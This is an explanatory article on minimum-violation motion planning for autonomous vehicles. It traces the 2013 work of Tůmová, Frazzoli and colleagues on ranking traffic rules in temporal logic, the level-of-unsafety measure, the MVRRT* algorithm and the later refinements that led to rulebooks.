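# Minimum-Violation Motion Planning by Emilio Frazzoli and Colleagues, and How It Led to Rulebooks

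## Why a self-driving car needs a way to choose which rule to break

Minimum-violation motion planning is a method for finding a robot's route when no route obeys every rule. An engineer writes the rules in a formal language and ranks them, and the planner looks for the route that reaches the goal while breaking the rules as little as possible, given their ranking. Jana Tůmová, then a doctoral student at Masaryk University in Brno, developed the method with Emilio Frazzoli and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they published it in three papers in 2013. Their main example was the self-driving car. Some of the same ideas reappeared in 2019 in rulebooks, a scheme that Frazzoli's company nuTonomy used to rank driving rules.

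On a street with one lane in each direction, a self-driving car comes up behind a parked car blocking the right-hand lane. It can wait, cross the centre line into the oncoming lane, or mount the sidewalk. Waiting breaks no traffic rule, but it could last hours and keeps the car from reaching its destination. Most human drivers would check for traffic and cross the line without thinking of it as an offence. In *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning*, the doctoral thesis behind two of the papers, Tůmová (2013) described this case with two rules, "Never enter the left lane" and "Never enter the sidewalk", and ranked the second above the first. The car should break the lane rule to get past, and break the sidewalk rule only if that is not enough.

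An engineer can program that preference by hand, as MIT did for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA had driverless cars negotiate city streets and traffic rules. *Algorithms for Autonomous Urban Navigation with Formal Specifications* (Chaudhari, 2014) describes the software in MIT's entry, a converted Land Rover called Talos. The software treated the left lane as a virtual obstacle. If a blockage in the right lane held the car up for 15 seconds, the software removed such obstacles selectively until it found a reasonable plan. This worked well enough for Talos to drive about 60 miles in about six hours and finish fourth. Chaudhari, whose thesis Frazzoli supervised, objected that such methods together produce conflicting rules and preset numbers that are very hard to design and debug, and a car whose safety is hard to guarantee.

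Talos also had a collision in that event. Cornell University's car had stalled in the road because of a software bug, and Talos waited, then started to drive around it. As Talos came close, the Cornell car moved forward because of a fail-safe rule against being too near another vehicle, and the two collided. Chaudhari partly blamed the Cornell car's fail-safe rules, which were each reasonable alone but had no clear order of priority. A better ranking would not have fixed every problem, since Talos had also failed to recognise the stalled object as a car that might start moving.

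### Road rules in temporal logic

By 2007 computer scientists had a precise language for rules of this kind. It came from model checking, a method for automatically proving that hardware or software behaves as its designers require, and roboticists had begun to use it for planning.

The planner first needs a model of the vehicle. A *state* is one situation the vehicle can be in. On a map divided into cells, a car facing east in one cell is in a different state from a car facing north in the same cell. The model also lists which states the car can reach from each state in a single move. Each state has a *label*, the set of basic facts that are true in it. A car facing north on the sidewalk has the label {sidewalk, facing north}. A car facing north in a westbound lane has the label {westbound lane, facing north}, and the planner can detect from the mismatch that the car is pointing the wrong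 way. A *trace* is the sequence of states the vehicle passes through. For example, a car that goes around an obstacle might have the trace right lane, left lane, left lane, right lane.

Rules are statements about traces. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, builds them out of basic facts, the ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or", and a few operators that refer to time:

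| Operator | Symbol | When it holds | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | the condition is true now and in every later state | the car is never on the sidewalk: G ¬sidewalk |
| eventually | F | the condition is true now or in some later state | the car reaches its destination: F goal |
| next | X | the condition is true in the following state | a car on the sidewalk leaves it at the next step: G (sidewalk ⇒ X ¬sidewalk) |
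| until | U | the second condition comes true at some point, and the first is true in every state before that | the car stands still until the oncoming lane is clear: stopped U clear |

The sign ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". The basic operators are "next" and "until". "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens. "Until" is slightly stronger than in English because the second condition must eventually become true. If the oncoming lane never clears, a car that waits forever breaks the last rule in the table. Logicians usually interpret LTL over infinite sequences, which suits a robot that patrols a building indefinitely. Because a drive ends, the 2013 papers use a version for finite traces to express road rules.

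A computer checks a rule by turning it into a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads the labels of a trace one by one and moves between a handful of internal states. If it ends in an accepting state, the trace obeys the rule. The automaton for "never on the sidewalk" needs only one state, with a loop that reads any label without "sidewalk" in it. If a label contains "sidewalk", the automaton has no available move and rejects the trace. Tůmová's thesis gives a less trivial example, a rule against weaving, which requires a car that returns from the sidewalk to the road to stay on the road for at least four steps. That automaton has five states. One means that all is well, one means that the car is on the sidewalk, and the other three count the steps since it left the sidewalk. If the car mounts the sidewalk again before the count is complete, the automaton rejects the trace.

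Given a model of the car and an automaton for the rules, the planner tracks both together and searches for a trace that the automaton accepts.

### What planners did when the rules conflicted

Frazzoli's group had tried this on the Urban Challenge. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments* (Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011) translated DARPA's requirements for road driving into LTL, including speed limits, stop lines and the order of precedence at intersections. Software then built a controller that obeyed all of them. The paper treated the problem as a game in which the surrounding traffic tries to make the car break a rule, so a winning controller obeys the rules whatever the traffic does, within certain assumptions. In the paper's example, the resulting automata had between 571 and 2,434 states and took at most 6.5 seconds each to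 compute.

The rule about staying in lane has an exception there for the parked car. The exception takes effect when the self-driving car has stopped in its proper lane with an obstacle ahead and nothing coming the other way, and the lane rule does not apply while it is in effect. This is tidier than a timer and a virtual obstacle, and it comes with a proof. But somebody still has to foresee each conflict and write an exception for it, and this one covers only a street with a free left lane. To make the full set of rules satisfiable, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues added eleven assumptions about the world. The third is "The road is not blocked", so the question of whether the car may ever use the sidewalk cannot come up.

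If the assumptions are too weak and the requirements conflict, the software cannot produce a controller and instead returns a list of starting situations from which the environment can force a violation. An engineer can use that list to repair the specification, but a car on the road would still have no controller to drive it.

Karaman and Frazzoli (2009), in *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Deterministic µ-Calculus Specifications*, had worked on a different weakness, the map. If an engineer divides the world into cells in advance, the cells may be too crude to contain a route that really exists. Their planner instead picked vehicle states at random, linked them into a growing graph of motions that the vehicle could perform, and checked after each addition whether the graph contained a trace that met the specification. They wrote the specifications in a relative of LTL that is more expressive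 but, as they admitted, hard for people to read. The last of the 2013 papers built on this random sampling. However, Karaman and Frazzoli still handled impossible tasks in the usual way. Their planner had to find a control law if the vehicle could satisfy the specification, and to "return failure" if it could not.

In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) reviewed earlier work on planning with temporal logic and found that all of it aimed to find a strategy that satisfies the specification, and to report failure if there is none. Such a specification joins all the rules with "and", so breaking one rule makes the whole statement false. A route that crosses the centre line for two seconds and a route that runs along the sidewalk for a mile both make it false, so the planner has no grounds for preferring either.

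The 2013 papers cite a few other researchers who were working on the same gap as the closest related work. In 2011 and 2012, Vasumathi Raman and Hadas Kress-Gazit worked on diagnosing whether a robot cannot achieve a task only because of the particular robot and its surroundings or because of the specification itself. Kris Hauser's "minimum constraint removal" problem, from 2012, is to find the smallest set of constraints that a planner must give up for a solution to exist. This yields a route past the parked car, but because it counts constraints, it treats a short time in the wrong lane the same as a long one.

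Tůmová and colleagues considered a 2011 paper by Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner the closest to their own. Damm and Finkbeiner's method takes a list of LTL formulas in order of importance and finds the longest run of formulas, starting from the top, that a car can guarantee regardless of disturbances. Tůmová's approach leaves out disturbances. In the thesis's model, each move has one certain result and nothing in the environment acts against the car. The problem therefore took less computation to solve, but the approach gave up the protection against badly behaved traffic that the 2011 game had offered.

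### The three papers of 2013

To choose between bad routes, a planner needs a score for each route and a way to compare scores when the rules differ in importance. The group compared scores by *lexicographic order*, the order of words in a dictionary. Each route gets a list of numbers that measure its violations, starting with the most important rules. The planner compares the first numbers, and compares the second only if the first are equal. Suppose the first number counts steps on the sidewalk and the second counts steps in the wrong lane. Then (0, 50) beats (1, 0), so the planner prefers fifty steps in the wrong lane to one on the sidewalk. A planner that added the numbers would choose the other route. An engineer who adopts lexicographic order therefore has to accept any number of violations of a less important rule to avoid a single violation of a more important one.

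The first paper, *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, appeared in April 2013 at the conference Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC) in Philadelphia. Tůmová and Hall wrote it with Sertac Karaman, Frazzoli and the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus. It deals with the blocked lane directly. The car has to get from A to B on a map of cells under ranked safety rules, and the planner scores each trace by its "level of unsafety", which grows with the number of steps that break a rule.

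The second paper, by Tůmová, Luis Reyes Castro, Karaman, Frazzoli and Rus, followed in June at the American Control Conference. It deals with long-running missions, such as visiting two regions again and again. Each mission is an LTL formula with a reward, and the planner maximises the total reward of the formulas that the robot satisfies. Tůmová and colleagues found a way to do this in one search, whereas trying every subset of n formulas can take 2ⁿ. Suitable rewards reproduce the dictionary order. For example, if three formulas are worth 4, 2 and 1, satisfying the first earns more than satisfying the other two together. They tested the method on a simulated military rescue in which no plan could save every captive and bring every vehicle home.

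Rewards of this sort are all or nothing. A car that must always keep to its lane loses the whole reward the first time it crosses the line, and after that the reward gives it no incentive to return quickly. An all-or-nothing reward does little harm in a rescue, where a captive is either saved or not. Tůmová wanted a measure of how long or how badly a car breaks a road rule, which is why the later work on driving builds on the April paper.

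The third paper, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, appeared in December at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (CDC). In it, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari, Tůmová, Karaman, Frazzoli and Rus (2013) replaced the fixed map of cells with randomly sampled states of a car that moves continuously. They called the resulting algorithm MVRRT*.

Frazzoli co-wrote all three papers but is first author of none. According to the appendix to Tůmová's thesis, she was the leading author of the first two and helped formulate the problems, solve them and write every section. Gavin Hall is credited as the main programmer for the first paper, and Reyes Castro as the programmer of the second paper's case study, in the notes at the end of the thesis's chapter on least-violating planning. Frazzoli and Rus had hosted Tůmová in their groups at MIT, where work on the second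 paper began. Frazzoli, a senior co-author, brought his earlier research with Karaman on sampling and with Wongpiromsarn on traffic rules. The formal methods seem to have come largely from Tůmová. In the acknowledgements of Chaudhari's 2014 thesis, he thanks Tůmová for first introducing him to the computer science at its core.

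## How violations are measured and the least-violating route is found

### Rewards for rules obeyed in full

In the June 2013 paper, Tůmová and colleagues pointed out that their all-or-nothing rewards reproduce the dictionary order if the reward for satisfying the i-th of n formulas is 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Each reward is then one more than the sum of all the later ones, however long the list is.

Other rewards work too, as long as each is larger than the sum of all the lower ones. In the rescue example, each captive brought home was worth 10 and each of the three vehicles was worth 1, so one captive was worth more than all three vehicles together. The best plan sacrificed one aircraft and brought back two of the three captives.

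*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to self-driving cars. The reward for obeying each rule is slightly more than twice the reward for obeying the rule ranked just below it (2.01 times in the simulations). The margin above two leaves room for a small extra term that breaks ties between routes that obey the same rules. Because the result is a single number, ordinary optimisation software can work with it. The planner produced new plans 7 to 10 times a second.

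This depends on each rule having only two outcomes. Suppose the planner counts steps instead, and penalizes a step on the sidewalk 100 times as much as a step in the wrong lane. Then 101 steps in the wrong lane carry a larger penalty than one step on the sidewalk, so the planner chooses the sidewalk. Raising the ratio to 1,000 only moves the crossover to 1,001 steps. If the number of wrong-lane steps has no upper limit, no ratio is large enough to rule this out.

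A fixed map does set a limit, since the best route never has to pass through the same situation twice, but the ratio needed may grow with the map. If the planner measures violations in seconds or metres, even a limit does not help. Two routes may differ by only a millionth of a second on the sidewalk, and for any fixed weight, some difference is small enough for the lane rule to outweigh it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point to the general result that a lexicographic order on continuous values usually has no equivalent single-number score. A planner that grades violations and ranks them strictly therefore has to keep their scores separate.

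### The level of unsafety

The April 2013 paper does keep them apart, and the thesis gives the full account. Tůmová measures how badly a trace breaks one rule by asking how much of the trace would have to go for the rest to be legal:

level of unsafety = (fewest states to delete so that the remainder obeys the rule) × (weight of the rule)

The states left after deletion need not form a route the car could drive. Deleting a state may leave a jump between two distant cells, but the rule's automaton reads only labels. An empty trace obeys every rule by convention, so deleting every state always works and the level is always finite. The level is zero exactly when the original trace obeys the rule.

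Tůmová's example is a trace through the regions A, D, C, E, C, B, with two rules. The first rule, "Never enter region C", has weight 1. The trace visits C twice, and both visits must be deleted to satisfy the rule, so the level is 2. The second rule, that the robot may visit D only after E, has weight 3. The trace visits D before E, and deleting that one state is enough to satisfy the rule, so the level is 1 × 3 = 3. The shorter trace A, D, B has a level of 0 for the first rule but still 3 for the second.

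Each rule belongs to a *priority class*. The planner adds up the levels of the rules within each class, lists the totals with the most important class first, and compares the lists in lexicographic order. If both of Tůmová's rules are in one class, the longer trace scores 5 and the shorter one 3. If the rule about D is in a higher class of its own, the scores are (3, 2) and (3, 0). The planner prefers the shorter trace in both cases. If two routes tie in every class, it takes the one with the smaller total distance.

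Every candidate route must reach the goal. This is a requirement rather than one of the ranked rules, so the planner never compares a violation with staying put. If the only way to the goal runs along the sidewalk, the car drives on the sidewalk, however highly the engineer has ranked the rule against it. The map of possible moves therefore has to exclude anything the car must never do, such as driving through an obstacle.

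Counting states works well if every move is about the same length. If lengths vary, Tůmová doubted that the count fits a rule such as "Do not stay in the left lane", where the distance or time spent there ought to matter. An alternative measure adds up the lengths of the moves that lead into the deleted states, so two deleted states reached by moves of 5 and 40 metres count as 45 instead of 2. But the plain count seems right for "Never enter the left lane", so Tůmová also defined a combined measure, in which the engineer chooses whether each rule is measured by count or by length. If one class contains both kinds of rule, the weights also have to convert steps into metres. Reyes Castro and colleagues measured violations by time for a car in continuous motion. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) later changed the measure again so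 that it could count events such as lane changes.

### Turning the rules into a shortest-path problem

Tůmová's algorithm finds the best route under this definition by building the deletions into the automata. This avoids trying every possible deletion in every trace. A trace of only 20 states has more than a million subsets that could be deleted, and the number of traces is enormous.

The algorithm adds a loop to every state of each rule's automaton. The loop reads any label and returns to the same state, so the automaton always has a move. Taking the loop adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight, while the original moves add none. Because the state doesn't change, taking the loop has the same effect as deleting the label. For "never on the sidewalk", the one-state automaton can now read a sidewalk label with a penalty of 1. Tůmová proved that the smallest total penalty with which the enlarged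 automaton can accept a trace equals the trace's level of unsafety for that rule.

The rule against weaving, which requires four steps on the road after a return from the sidewalk, shows why the loops must be available even where the automaton has an ordinary move. Suppose the car leaves the sidewalk for one step and then drives along it for five more, and the rule has weight 3. If the automaton makes its ordinary move on the road step, it begins counting road steps and has no ordinary move for the next five labels. Ignoring those five labels gives a penalty of 5 × 3 = 15. If the automaton ignores the road step instead, the penalty is only 3, because it then treats the next five labels as if the car had never left the sidewalk. The level of unsafety is the smaller penalty, 3.

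The algorithm then merges the automata into one, whose states record the current state of every rule's automaton. Each of its moves has a list of penalties, one for each priority class. Combining this automaton with the model of the car gives the *product graph*. Each node pairs a state of the car with a state of the merged automaton, and each edge represents one move of the car together with each automaton's response to the new label. An edge's weight is the list of penalties followed by the distance. With two classes, for example, driving one cell north in a southbound lane might have the weight (0, 1, 1).

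The remaining step is a shortest-path search, for which Tůmová used Edsger Dijkstra's standard 1959 algorithm. It records the lowest total weight found so far for reaching each node, repeatedly takes the unsettled node with the lowest total, and checks whether going through that node gives a lower total for its neighbours. The only change is that weights are lists, which the algorithm adds entry by entry and compares lexicographically. Dijkstra's method still works because no entry is negative and because adding the same list to two others never changes their order.

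Every path through the product graph to the goal consists of a trace and a choice of which labels to ignore for each rule. The path's weight is the penalty for those choices plus the distance. For a given trace, the lowest possible penalty equals the trace's level of unsafety. The shortest path, which has the lowest weight, therefore gives a trace with the lowest level of unsafety of any that reach the goal, and the smallest distance among those with that level. The car's half of each node on this path gives the route.

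The search time grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph, but each rule multiplies that size by the number of states in the rule's automaton. On a map with 960 car states, ten rules with five automaton states each would give more than nine billion nodes.

### Six drives on a road grid

Tůmová tested the method on a simulated street map of 20 by 12 cells. The car can face north, east, south or west in each of the 240 cells, which makes 960 states. From any state it can move into the cell ahead, to its left or to its right, and it then faces the direction it moved. Each road has a lane in each direction, with sidewalk alongside. The car starts near the bottom left corner facing east and must reach a goal area near the top.

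The four rules fall into two classes. The higher class contains "never be on the sidewalk" and a rule against weaving between sidewalk and road. The lower class contains "never head the wrong way" and a rule against weaving in and out of the wrong lane. In each class, the simple rule has weight 1 and the weaving rule has weight 3. The simple rules need one automaton state each and the weaving rules need five each, which gives 1 × 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 combinations of automaton states. With 960 car states, the product graph has 24,000 nodes.

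The six cases differ only in where the obstacles are on the three north–south roads. Each result lists the penalty for the sidewalk class, the penalty for the direction class and the distance.

| Case | Obstacles | Route found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | none | a shortest legal route | (0, 0, 20) |
| II | in the right-hand lane of the left and middle roads | detour along the right-hand road | (0, 0, 30) |
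| III | one on each of the three roads | into the wrong lane and back around one obstacle | (0, 4, 22) |
| IV | left and middle roads fully blocked, two obstacles close together on the right-hand road | wrong lane past both obstacles without returning in between | (0, 7, 32) |
| V | as in IV, with more obstacles that leave no way through without the sidewalk | sidewalk on the right-hand road | (3, 1, 32) |
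| VI | all roads blocked in a different arrangement | sidewalk beside the middle road, then straight onto the top road | (3, 1, 20) |

Cases II and III show the effect of the strict ranking. In case II the car drives 30 units, 50% farther than on the empty map, to avoid breaking any rule. Judging from case III, changing lanes to get around one of the obstacles would have shortened the drive to about 22 units but required four wrong-way steps. The car crosses into the other lane only in case III, where no legal route is left. Two of its four penalty points come from driving north in the southbound lane, and the other two from facing sideways while it changes lanes.

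Case II is a mild test, however, because a planner that simply added penalties to distance would also have taken the detour if the penalty for each wrong-way step were more than 2 units (22 + 4 × 2 = 30). With a longer detour, the two planners could choose different routes. At a penalty of 10 units a step, the adding planner would change lanes once the detour exceeded 62 units, while Tůmová's planner would take a detour of any length.

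The abstract of the April paper by Tůmová and colleagues describes the output as a motion that "violates only lowest priority rules for the shortest amount of time". Cases V and VI show that this is slightly too strong. When every route uses the sidewalk, the planner also breaks the higher-class rule, for as few steps as it can. Distance also decides the outcome in case VI. Returning to the northbound lane of the middle road would have given (3, 1, 22), so the car stays on the sidewalk until it can turn directly onto the top road, which saves two units of distance.

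The penalties in these two cases do not quite match the formulas. Under Tůmová's formula for the direction rule, the car complies only in a cell where the road runs the way the car is facing. A sidewalk cell has no road direction, so the three sidewalk steps should also have counted against the direction class. The reported total of 1 includes only the moment when the car rejoins the road at the wrong angle. To get that total, an engineer would have to add an exception for sidewalks to the rule.

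The program was slow. In MATLAB on a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory, building the product graph took about 8 minutes in each case, and the search took between 1 and 20 minutes. A graph of 24,000 nodes is small for Dijkstra's algorithm, so much of this time probably comes from the implementation. The search took longer when the final route had a higher total weight, as expected, because the algorithm settles nodes in order of their total weight from the start and has to explore everywhere the car can go legally before it reaches any route with a violation. The study shows that the method finds the intended routes on a map where nothing moves, but not that a car could use it in traffic.

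### The price of a strict ranking

*Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications*, a 2014 account of the work by Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues, calls a rule in a higher class "infinitely more important" than one in a lower class. Taken literally, this leads to odd choices. Halder and colleagues give the example of two routes that score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A strict ranking selects the first, accepting fifty times as much violation of the less important rule to reduce violation of the more important one by 0.001, a choice few drivers would agree with. The problem is less visible on Tůmová's grid, where the smallest possible reduction is a whole step, than with a measure in seconds or metres.

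The 2013 scheme partly solves this by letting an engineer put two rules in the same class if one should be able to outweigh the other. Tůmová did this with the rules against weaving and driving in the wrong lane. Moving back into the right lane between two obstacles and out again is dangerous, but so is a long drive on the wrong side of the road, and neither rule should always take priority. With weight 3, a weaving manoeuvre adds 3, 6 or 9 points, depending on whether the car spends one, two or three steps in the right lane. Ten wrong-way steps add 10 points, so the planner chooses to weave once rather than drive ten extra steps against the traffic. In case IV the obstacles are close together, and staying in the wrong lane past both of them adds fewer points than weaving.

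These weights can penalize a car more for coming closer to meeting a rule. A car that spends three steps in the right lane has almost met the four-step requirement, yet it gets three times the penalty of a car that leaves after one, because the measure counts the states to delete, which here are the steps in the right lane. Tůmová mentions that writing separate rules for the shorter manoeuvres, with their own weights, could fix this.

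Putting every rule in one class removes the ranking and leaves only a weighted sum, while giving each rule its own class prevents any trade-offs between rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes these two extremes as special cases of rulebooks, which also allow incomplete rankings. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, still defines the problem with both a hierarchy of rules and a weight for each rule. But classes only help with conflicts that the engineer has thought about, and a tiny reduction in violations of a higher class still takes priority over a huge reduction in a lower one.

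Halder and colleagues deal with this by sorting the violation of each rule into a few levels of severity, so that speeding by 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour can count as the same and speeding by 10 as worse. Because each rule now has a limited number of levels, a route can again be scored with a single number. The weights are powers of two, as in the 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ method, but each rule gets enough binary digits to hold all its levels. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, and the rules in order of rank are to avoid a collision, to make progress and to stay in lane. These have 2, 7 and 4 possible levels, which fit into 1, 3 and 2 binary digits, so the weights are 32, 4 and 1. A route that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane has levels (0, 1, 1) and scores 5. One that stays in lane but makes little progress has levels (0, 5, 0) and scores 20, and one that collides has levels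 (1, 4, 0) and scores 48.

Rounding makes two routes equal on a rule when they fall into the same level, so a less important rule may reverse their original order. Two routes on either side of a boundary still differ by a full level, however close they are. In tests on 10,000 random problems, Halder and colleagues found that finer levels brought the results closer to the exact ranking. But finer levels also bring back the sensitivity to small differences that rounding was meant to remove, so the engineer has to choose how much of it to keep.

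Many planners use a weighted sum anyway, because it is fast, needing only one optimisation. An exact ranking with three classes takes four, one for each class and one for performance, and a car may have to repeat them 10 to 100 times a second. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics studied when a weighted sum gives the same answer as the ranking. For problems with a suitable (convex) shape, they could calculate weights that reproduce the ranking exactly at a given moment. The three weights came out nearly equal in nine of the eleven types of driving situation for which they calibrated weights, so the large factors that engineers usually put between classes, such as 100 to 10 to 1, are often unnecessary.

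They also found that the form of the penalty affects whether any weights can reproduce the ranking exactly. If the penalty is the square of the violation, a very small violation adds almost nothing to the total penalty, so when a rule prevents better performance, the planner will break it slightly however large its finite weight. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, exact weights do exist, but in simulated driving no single set remained valid at all the sampled moments of an episode, and a set that reproduced the ranking at one moment typically no longer did at the next.

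## Planning for a car that moves continuously

On Tůmová's grid, a car facing north can move into the cell on its left and immediately face west, which no real car can do. The shortest route on the grid may therefore be impossible to drive, and a coarse grid may also leave out usable routes. Smaller cells help, but a car's state has three dimensions, two for position and one for heading, so halving the spacing in each multiplies the number of states by eight.

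For their December 2013 paper, Reyes Castro and colleagues gave up the grid and modelled the vehicle as a *Dubins car*, which drives forward at a constant speed v and can only steer. If x and y are its position, θ its heading and u the steering input, it moves according to

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u, with |u| ≤ 1.

The limit on u gives the car a minimum turning radius. The mathematician Lester Dubins showed in 1957 that, without obstacles, the quickest path between two states of such a car consists only of straight lines and turns at the minimum radius. A computer can calculate these paths quickly, so it can join any two states with a path that the car can drive.

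### How MVRRT* builds a route

MVRRT* joins many such paths together. It extends RRT*, an algorithm that Karaman and Frazzoli published in 2011, which finds short routes around obstacles by growing a tree of randomly chosen states. (RRT stands for "rapidly-exploring random tree".) MVRRT* grows the product graph of car states and automaton states in the same way, by repeating six steps:

1. Sample: pick a position and heading at random.
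2. Find near neighbours: look up the existing samples within a distance of γ(log n / n)^(1/d), where n is the number of samples so far, d is the number of dimensions and γ is a constant. The distance shrinks as the samples fill the space, so the expected number of neighbours grows only as fast as log n.
3. Steer: calculate the quickest path from each neighbour to the new state, and discard any path that hits an obstacle.
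4. Connect: add nodes to the product graph that pair the new state with each automaton state the rules allow it to have, including those reached by ignoring a label at a penalty.
5. Update: give each new node the parent that leads to the lowest level of unsafety, in lexicographic order. If several parents tie, take the one with the shortest travel time.
6. Rewire: check whether any neighbour would do better with a route through the new state, and if so, change its parent.

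The planner can stop after any round. It finds the best route so far by taking the best node in the goal area and following its parents back to the start.

The level of unsafety now depends on time, so an edge that takes two seconds and breaks a rule of weight 3 adds 6 to the total for that rule's class. The theory also requires the label to change at most once along an edge. Otherwise a path between two states on the road could cut across a corner of the sidewalk without the automata reading the label "sidewalk".

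Step 2 is less suited to cars because they cannot slide sideways. A state half a metre to the side is close on the map, but a car may need to drive a long loop to reach it. Chaudhari noted that a car therefore cannot quickly reach most of the states within the search distance, and recommended searching a box whose shape fits the car's possible motions.

Reyes Castro and colleagues proved that MVRRT* is asymptotically optimal, which means that its route converges to the best route with probability one as the number of samples grows without limit. Their proof, which they only sketched, covers the best route with a chain of small overlapping balls. The balls shrink as the number of samples grows, but slowly enough that each ball eventually contains a sample. The planner can link the samples in neighbouring balls, so the graph contains a route that stays close to the best one.

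Each round takes O(m² log n) time, where m is the number of states in the merged automaton. The new state has about log n neighbours, and for each neighbour the planner may have to check every pair of automaton states, one at each end of the edge.

### Simulations and a golf cart

For the tests, Reyes Castro and colleagues wrote four road rules in three priority classes:

| Class | Rule | Weight | What counts |
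|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | do not drive on the sidewalk | 1 | time |
| 2 | do not cross a solid centre line | 1 | crossings |
| 3 | drive in the correct direction | 1 | time |
| 3 | do not cross a dotted centre line | 10 | crossings |

Their automata read labels in pairs, one for each end of an edge, so they can recognise a line crossing directly. Each rule needs only one automaton state, so m is 1 and the factor m² has no effect. The tests therefore did not show how the planner performs on rules that need memory, such as Tůmová's rule against weaving.

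The simulated car had to get past stationary obstacles on a small road network. Without any rules, the planner found a route along the sidewalk with a travel cost of 88.3. With the sidewalk and direction rules, the car stayed on the road and passed two obstacles, moving back into its own lane between them. This route had a travel cost of 122.3 and scored 46.4 for driving in the wrong direction.

Adding the rule against crossing a dotted line stopped the weaving. The car now stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both obstacles. This route scored 84.1, while the weaving route scored 87.4. Judging by the scores, the weaving route probably crosses the line four times and the other one twice. If so, reducing the rule's weight from 10 to 8 would have changed the outcome, because the weaving route would then have had the lower score.

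In two further examples, the route improved as the planner ran. In the first, the best route after 60 seconds scored (0, 0, 28.3). After 120 seconds the planner had found a long detour that scored (0, 0, 1.6), breaking the direction rule only briefly as the car turned into a lane. The detour had a travel cost of 215.8, but the planner chose it because travel time only breaks ties. In the second example, which included a solid line, the score fell from (0, 2, 48.1) to (0, 1, 25.17) when the planner found a route that crossed the solid line once instead of twice. Reyes Castro and colleagues gave inconsistent running times for this example, 15 and 300 seconds in the text but 20 and 120 in a caption. The caption also lists three crossings of a dotted line on the final route, which at 10 points each should add up to more than 25.17.

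A car that set off after 60 seconds in the first example would have broken the rules of the third class far more than it had to. Asymptotic optimality does not prevent this, because it describes what happens in the limit and gives no estimate of how far the current route is from the best one. The running times are outdated, since they come from a 2.2 GHz processor in 2013, and researchers have since run much larger tests. In 2026 Halder and colleagues tested their planner with 12 rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations.

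The group also ran MVRRT* on a self-driving Yamaha golf cart at the National University of Singapore, as part of a project on cars that passengers can summon. The cart took the lanes and sidewalks from a prepared map and detected obstacles with laser range finders. To save time, the software deleted the parts of the graph that the cart could no longer reach, and it stopped adding samples once the level of unsafety had nearly stopped improving. The cart drove at about 10 km/h while planning. It moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own lane, although cutting through the oncoming lane would have been quicker because the road curved to the right and traffic drove on the left. This was a demonstration, and Reyes Castro and colleagues did not report how many runs they made or how many succeeded.

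As on Tůmová's grid, every path had to avoid obstacles. This was a strict requirement rather than one of the ranked rules, so the planner could not accept a collision to better satisfy a rule. If obstacles blocked every path to the goal, the planner could not return a route.

### The 2020 version

One of Singapore's driving handbooks advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a double white line. If a car is badly parked beside such a line, a driver may have to break one of these rules. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues opened their 2020 paper with this example of the conflicts that these planners are meant to resolve. They wanted a planner fast enough to replan constantly in traffic, and they saw the automata as the obstacle because the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the rules.

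Wongpiromsarn and colleagues solved this problem by allowing only simpler rules. Each rule must require a condition to hold at all times, and the condition may refer only to the present state and the next one. Examples are "always stay on the road" and "if the car is in the right lane, it is still in the right lane next". Repeating a label must also not change whether a trace obeys the rule, because the number of samples along a stretch of road is arbitrary. This excludes Tůmová's rule requiring four steps on the road, which counts steps. They found that the allowed rules could express all the Urban Challenge requirements that the group had formalised in 2011 and all the rules in the 2013 simulations.

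The planner can check such a rule on each edge from the labels along that edge, without remembering earlier states. It therefore needs only a graph of car states, with no automaton or product graph. If K is the number of automaton states, this cuts the total time for n samples from O(K² n log n) to O(n log n), the same as for ordinary RRT*. For a merged automaton with 25 states, like the one on Tůmová's grid, the factor K² is 625. The 2013 simulations had already avoided this factor because their rules needed only one automaton state. The 2020 version permits only rules that avoid it.

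Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also changed how the planner measures violations. Suppose a car spends d₀ seconds in the right lane and then d₁ seconds in the left lane, and a rule requires a car in the right lane to stay there. Under the 2013 definition, deleting either part of the trace leaves a legal remainder, so the level of unsafety is the shorter of the two times, min(d₀, d₁). A car that changes lanes after 30 seconds and drives for 4 more scores 4, while one that changes after 2 seconds and drives for 100 more scores 2, although each changed lanes once. The new definition counts a forbidden transition as 1 however long the car spends on either side of it, so both cars score 1 and an engineer can ask the planner for as few lane changes as possible. Violations that consist of being in a forbidden state are still measured by time. The 2013 simulations had already counted line crossings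 individually, but as an exception to the 2013 definition.

The same drive can therefore get different scores under the same rule, depending on which definition the engineer uses. Halder and colleagues criticise planners based on LTL for this, because LTL only defines whether a trace obeys a rule, and engineers have to add a separate measure of violation. They use signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with built-in measures of how far a trace is from obeying a rule. But they also propose a new measure, so using a richer logic does not settle which measure to choose.

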